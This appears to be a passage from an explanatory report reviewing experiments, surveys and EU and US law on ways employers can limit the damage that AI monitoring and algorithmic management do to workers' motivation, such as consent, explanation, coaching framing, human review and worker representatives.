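| The principal imposed it on the agent | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| One player imposed it before either knew who would be the agent | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Both players had to ask for it before knowing their roles | 19.8 | 22.2 |

When the principal alone decided, the minimum left her 5.7 points worse off. When the minimum could have bound either player, she lost 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Across all pairs, including those without an agreement, a minimum that could bind either player caused no detectable loss. The results for pairs with an agreement are less clear, because in one estimate covering all rounds the loss was nearly as large as when the principal alone decided.

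When the minimum required both players' consent, agents gave 2.4 points more to a partner who wanted it than to one who didn't. Kessler and Leider conclude that consent makes control beneficial. But part of the difference comes from agents who punished a partner for refusing. An agent who had asked for the minimum gave about 5.6 points less if the partner had not asked for it too (*p* = 0.053), perhaps suspecting that the partner had hoped to give very little. When neither player asked for the minimum, agents gave 27.0 points, more than they gave to partners who wanted it, though these pairs may simply have been more trusting. The results suggest that agreement prevents the insult of imposed control, but they give no reason to think that agreed control does better than trust.

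The harm from one-sided control also depended on how strict the control was. In extra sessions with a minimum of 10, a principal who imposed it alone lost only 1.3 points, a loss that could be due to chance. An employer who sets such a minimum has less need of a remedy.

The people who objected to control were mostly those who used it less often themselves. Agents who had imposed the minimum in fewer than two-thirds of their rounds as principal gave 5.9 points less when someone imposed it on them. Those who had imposed it more often hardly reacted. So a team leader who manages her staff by call scores may not mind much if head office scores her too.

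Employers can't swap places with their staff at random, as the players did, but they can come closer to it by putting managers' calls through the same software or by letting staff vote on the criteria. Kessler and Leider cite an earlier experiment in which workers who could vote on a tax system became more productive over time than workers who had one imposed on them.

### Explaining the decision

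Explaining monitoring decisions to workers takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Kala and Lyons, online workers produced less when their employer monitored them, or stopped monitoring them, without explaining that the decision depended on their earlier productivity.

According to a news release from UC San Diego, highly productive workers didn't treat freedom from monitoring as a reward. They reported no greater job satisfaction and wanted more pay. An employer who offers her best call handlers unscored calls as a perk may therefore see no benefit.

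Bénabou and Tirole's theory does not easily explain why it does harm to leave workers uninformed about why they are being watched. Under the theory, telling a slow worker that her employer is watching her because she is slow should discourage her, since it is bad news about herself. Perhaps workers who are told nothing imagine something worse, or conclude that the employer acts arbitrarily.

Surveillance had no significant effect on average, so explaining it prevented a loss but did not make it a reliable way to raise output. Explanation may also be harder when AI makes the decision, because a manager who barely understands the scoring software, like many in the British call centres, can't tell a handler why her calls are under review.

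### Room to choose

If people dislike losing control over their work, an employer could let software advise them and leave the choice to them. Kyung's *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker?* describes a field experiment that tried this with members of one of Asia's largest unions for delivery riders, all of whom worked for an app with about 60% of the local market. Kyung randomly assigned the riders to three groups. In the first, an algorithm assigned each order and the rider had no say. In the second, riders picked from a list that the algorithm recommended. The third group worked without the algorithm.

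Riders who picked from the algorithm's list took longer to deliver than riders who had to take what it assigned, but they earned more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more skilled and more autonomous than both those riders and riders who worked without an algorithm. So the software didn't have to reduce autonomy. A short list of good options may have made choosing easier while leaving the decision to the riders.

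The experiment is valuable because it tested real workers on real orders, but its result is not a clear gain for the employer, since the platform wants fast deliveries and customers want hot food. Kyung suggests that more satisfied riders could also benefit the platform, but the gains in loyalty or service would have to outweigh the delay. The remedy also applies only to the instructions workers receive, as riders in the experiment could not choose how the app judged them.

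### A coach or a supervisor?

An employer can also change what monitoring is for. When Schlund and Zitek described the analysis of sales calls as a way to help people improve, participants no longer felt less free under an algorithm than under a person. They were also less inclined to resist the algorithm.

These were imagined jobs. In the closest field evidence, a study by Fouarge and colleagues, trainers used AI software to coach call-centre staff, and calls became shorter. The study didn't compare coaching with evaluation, so it can't show that using the software for coaching made the difference.

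Staff also have to believe an employer's promise to use monitoring only for coaching, because a recording made to help a handler improve can later be used in a disciplinary meeting. Co-op Legal Services says its scoring helps it coach staff, but its managers also use the pass and fail marks to analyse performance. The promise would be more convincing if managers who set pay could not see the scores, though no experiment has tested that arrangement.

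The meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues offers broader but weaker support for gentle monitoring. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but monitoring raised stress however the employer set it up.

Some employers rename AI supervision without changing it. Ride-hailing companies, for example, have presented software that tracks and penalizes drivers as a tool that supports them. In *The Effects of Autonomy and Task meaning in Algorithmic Management of Crowdwork*, Toyoda, Lucas and Gratch (2020) tested whether such labels affect the work. They hired people on Mechanical Turk to count cells in at least 25 microscope images. They told half that they were looking for malaria parasites and that accurate counts help with diagnosis, and asked the others to count "target objects" without telling them why.

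An AI compared every worker's counts with the right answers and commented on them. Some workers knew it as a supervisor, which told them what they "must" and "should" do, and others as a support agent, which offered suggestions they "may wish" to use. The researchers measured engagement by how closely a worker's counts rose and fell with the true number of cells, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no match. They measured accuracy by how close the counts were to the true numbers.

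| | Support agent | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose explained, engagement | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Purpose explained, accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| Purpose hidden, engagement | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Purpose hidden, accuracy | 84% | 86% |

When workers knew the purpose of the task, they were somewhat more engaged and accurate with the support agent, though the differences were marginally significant (*p* = 0.067 for engagement and 0.063 for accuracy). When they didn't know it, they were more engaged under the supervisor (*p* = 0.005), while accuracy did not differ significantly. This fits Deci and Ryan's account, because people who see no point in a task have little interest in it for control to reduce, and they may need someone to tell them that it matters.

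A nurse might therefore respond better to suggestions, and a parcel sorter to plain instructions. But giving work a purpose may also cause errors. Workers who knew the task was about malaria overcounted infected cells more often than the others did, presumably because they wanted to find them. The experiment also changed the label and the wording together, so it can't separate their effects. It had no group without an AI, so it can't show whether even the better label works better than no supervision.

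The support agent's comments had no visible consequences beyond the task. But a call handler who loses part of her bonus for ignoring a "suggestion" will soon realize that the agent is supervising her. Toyoda and colleagues note the ethical objection to labels that hide who is in control, and workers who discover the deception may resent it more than they would have resented supervision that was openly labeled.

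### A manager who can overrule the software

The delivery riders Li and Bitterly surveyed trusted their management more when human managers worked alongside the app, especially when riders could see those managers at work, for example holding morning meetings or publicly reversing a wrong penalty. Li and Bitterly conclude that having human managers is not enough if they stay out of sight.

The study didn't assign riders to the two arrangements at random, so firms that provide helpful managers may be better employers in other ways. The Kenyan experiment with remote workers, *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work*, provides better support for visible attention, but its monitors were checking up on people rather than defending them against software.

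A manager can also restore discipline by correcting wrong scores. In the earlier example, the software caught 60% of skimped calls but also failed 20% of good ones, so a £2 penalty didn't deter a handler who saved £1 by skimping. Suppose that a manager hears appeals and reverses three-quarters of the wrongful fails. The rate falls to 5%, and the condition becomes

(0.60 − 0.05) × £2 = £1.10 ≥ £1.

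A call-centre worker who can appeal to a manager has a reason to do the call well, even if she thinks no better of her employer. This assumes that appealing is easy, which it wasn't in some British call centres, and that the manager doesn't excuse workers who did skimp on their calls.

Adding a human manager to an AI system could provide a safeguard but also bring back some of the resentment that software avoids. People in experiments by Raveendhran and Fast preferred tracking by technology alone. Minecraft players with an AI-advised human manager still felt unfairly treated when their ratings were lower than their own assessment of themselves.

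The effect of involving a manager may depend on when she steps in. If software scores every call and she listens only when a handler asks her to, the handler deals with her mainly as someone who can help, whereas if she goes through every score and comments on the bad ones, he deals with her as a judge. Nobody has compared the two. In the experiments on helping colleagues and on workplace safety, people reacted almost as badly to a manager who used AI as to AI alone, so adding a manager probably doesn't achieve much by itself.

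Employers could also divide the work between software and people. Li and Bitterly recommend AI for scheduling and routine requests, and people for coaching, conflicts and crises, in line with the gaps in trust they found. The evidence is much weaker for Tong and colleagues' suggestion to divide feedback between the two according to workers' experience.

### Do employee representatives help?

Unions and works councils, which are elected bodies that represent staff, can negotiate what data an employer records and how she uses it. In theory, their involvement could weaken discipline by stopping her from using the data to punish people, but it could also reassure staff and preserve their goodwill.

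Worker representatives don't seem to keep monitoring out of workplaces. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces. About a quarter had a union, a works council or a similar body, and 27% used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. Workplaces with representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor performance this way than similar workplaces without them.

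Representation might be more common in firms that would have monitored anyway. To address this, Belloc and colleagues used laws that give staff the right to set up a representative body only when a workplace reaches a certain size. They compared workplaces within four employees of the threshold. Representation was 4.6 percentage points more common just above the threshold, and digital monitoring was also more common there.

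The second figure seems too large to be the effect of representation alone, since roughly every additional workplace that gained a representative body would also have had to take up monitoring. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the same thresholds may trigger other rules. The effect on monitoring was also no longer statistically significant when the comparison included only workplaces within three employees of a threshold.

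More importantly, employers' adoption of monitoring doesn't show how it affects workers' motivation, and Belloc and colleagues didn't measure effort or trust. Employers may monitor more where staff mind it less, or where representatives have made its use more acceptable. They may also be responding to a stronger workforce, but the link remained after Belloc and colleagues allowed for strikes and bad relations, which counts against that explanation.

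One exploratory result relates more closely to unmeasured conduct. In workplaces where many employees had to solve unfamiliar problems and staff had representatives, monitoring was associated with more small improvements in how work was done. Belloc and colleagues suggest that staff who have negotiated over monitoring are more willing to share ideas. That would matter to an employer whose experts might otherwise keep their knowledge to themselves. But the pattern appeared for only one of the four kinds of innovation they examined, so it merits further research but is not yet a reason to expect the benefit.

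### Remedies that failed

People often say that a machine judges by the wrong standards, and an employer might hope to reassure them by explaining that the AI looks for the same things a person would. Abel and colleagues tested this kind of explanation among unpaid food bank volunteers. They truthfully told some of those with an AI judge that it had instructions to be "human-like" and to consider how sympathetic, emotionally powerful and relatable each message was.

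The volunteers understood the message. About 56% of those judged by the AI that applied human criteria thought that emotional language and anecdotes mattered most for a good rating, compared with about 24% of those with the ordinary AI judge and 34% of those with human judges. But the message did not increase their effort, and they considered the AI no fairer and no better at recognizing good work. Abel and colleagues suggest that people doubt whether a machine can judge relatability, whatever its instructions are.

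Performance pay raised effort but left the gap between human and AI judging in place. A week after the task, volunteers who heard that their message had done well rated the process more highly, but those judged by an AI still rated it as less fair and less effective than those judged by people did.

There was no sign that AI judging reduced effort any less among volunteers who used AI at least several times a week, even though they considered it a more capable judge than other volunteers did. Frequent users differ from other people in many ways, so experience with a particular system could still help. But the result suggests that employers shouldn't count on the problem disappearing as their staff start using AI at home.

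None of these volunteers saw evidence of how accurately the AI had judged earlier messages. Seeing a record of good decisions might persuade people even though reading a description of the criteria did not, and it would address the doubts about the AI's ability that explain part of the lost effort.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly acted to protect workers' privacy, dignity and pay, but some of their rules resemble these remedies. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor them and what those systems take into account. Platforms must consult representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. A person must make any decision to suspend a worker's account or end her contract, and the worker can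 demand written reasons and a review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or their private conversations.

The directive covers delivery riders and others who work through platforms. The EU's AI Act also applies to ordinary employers. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It generally treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, so employers must inform staff and their representatives before using it and put competent people in charge of overseeing it. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed. Neither law protects Co-op Legal Services' staff in Britain.

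Some national laws go further. In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, employers need the works council's approval to introduce technology that monitors employees, as Belloc and colleagues describe. The EU's general data protection law also covers monitoring and restricts employers from using personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for. This gives some legal force to a promise to use scores only for coaching.

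In the United States, the rules vary by state. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California adopted privacy rules in 2025 that require larger businesses, from January 2027, to notify workers before using technology that replaces human judgement in decisions such as pay or dismissal. A stronger Californian bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

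The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they limit harm to motivation or conduct, and gives the closest legal rule for each.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Closest legal rule |
|---|---|---|
| A general rule, or one that protects property | Several paid experiments with human principals | None |
| Control that both sides accept | One large paid experiment with human principals | Works council approval in three countries |
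| Explaining the decision | An experiment with online workers under digital surveillance | Notice duties in the EU, New York and California |
| A choice among tasks | A field experiment with riders, whose deliveries were slower | None |
| Supportive wording | An experiment with online workers, in which it helped only meaningful work | None |
| Coaching instead of evaluation | An experiment with imagined jobs | EU limits on reusing personal data |
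| A manager who can overrule the AI | A survey of riders, without random assignment | Human review and oversight in the EU |
| Employee representatives | A survey of workplaces that did not measure effort | Information and consultation duties in the EU |

Kala and Lyons gave workers a reason for the employer's decision about them. The legal duty to give notice is weaker, because a notice can comply with New York's law by stating that the employer monitors calls and emails, without saying why. Consultation is also weaker than the consent in Kessler and Leider's game, because an employer can listen to objections and go ahead anyway.

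Human review is the most prominent legal safeguard, but the evidence that it preserves motivation is among the weakest for any design. Lawmakers have another good reason to require it, since a worker who loses her income to a software error needs someone who can correct it, whether or not the review motivates her.
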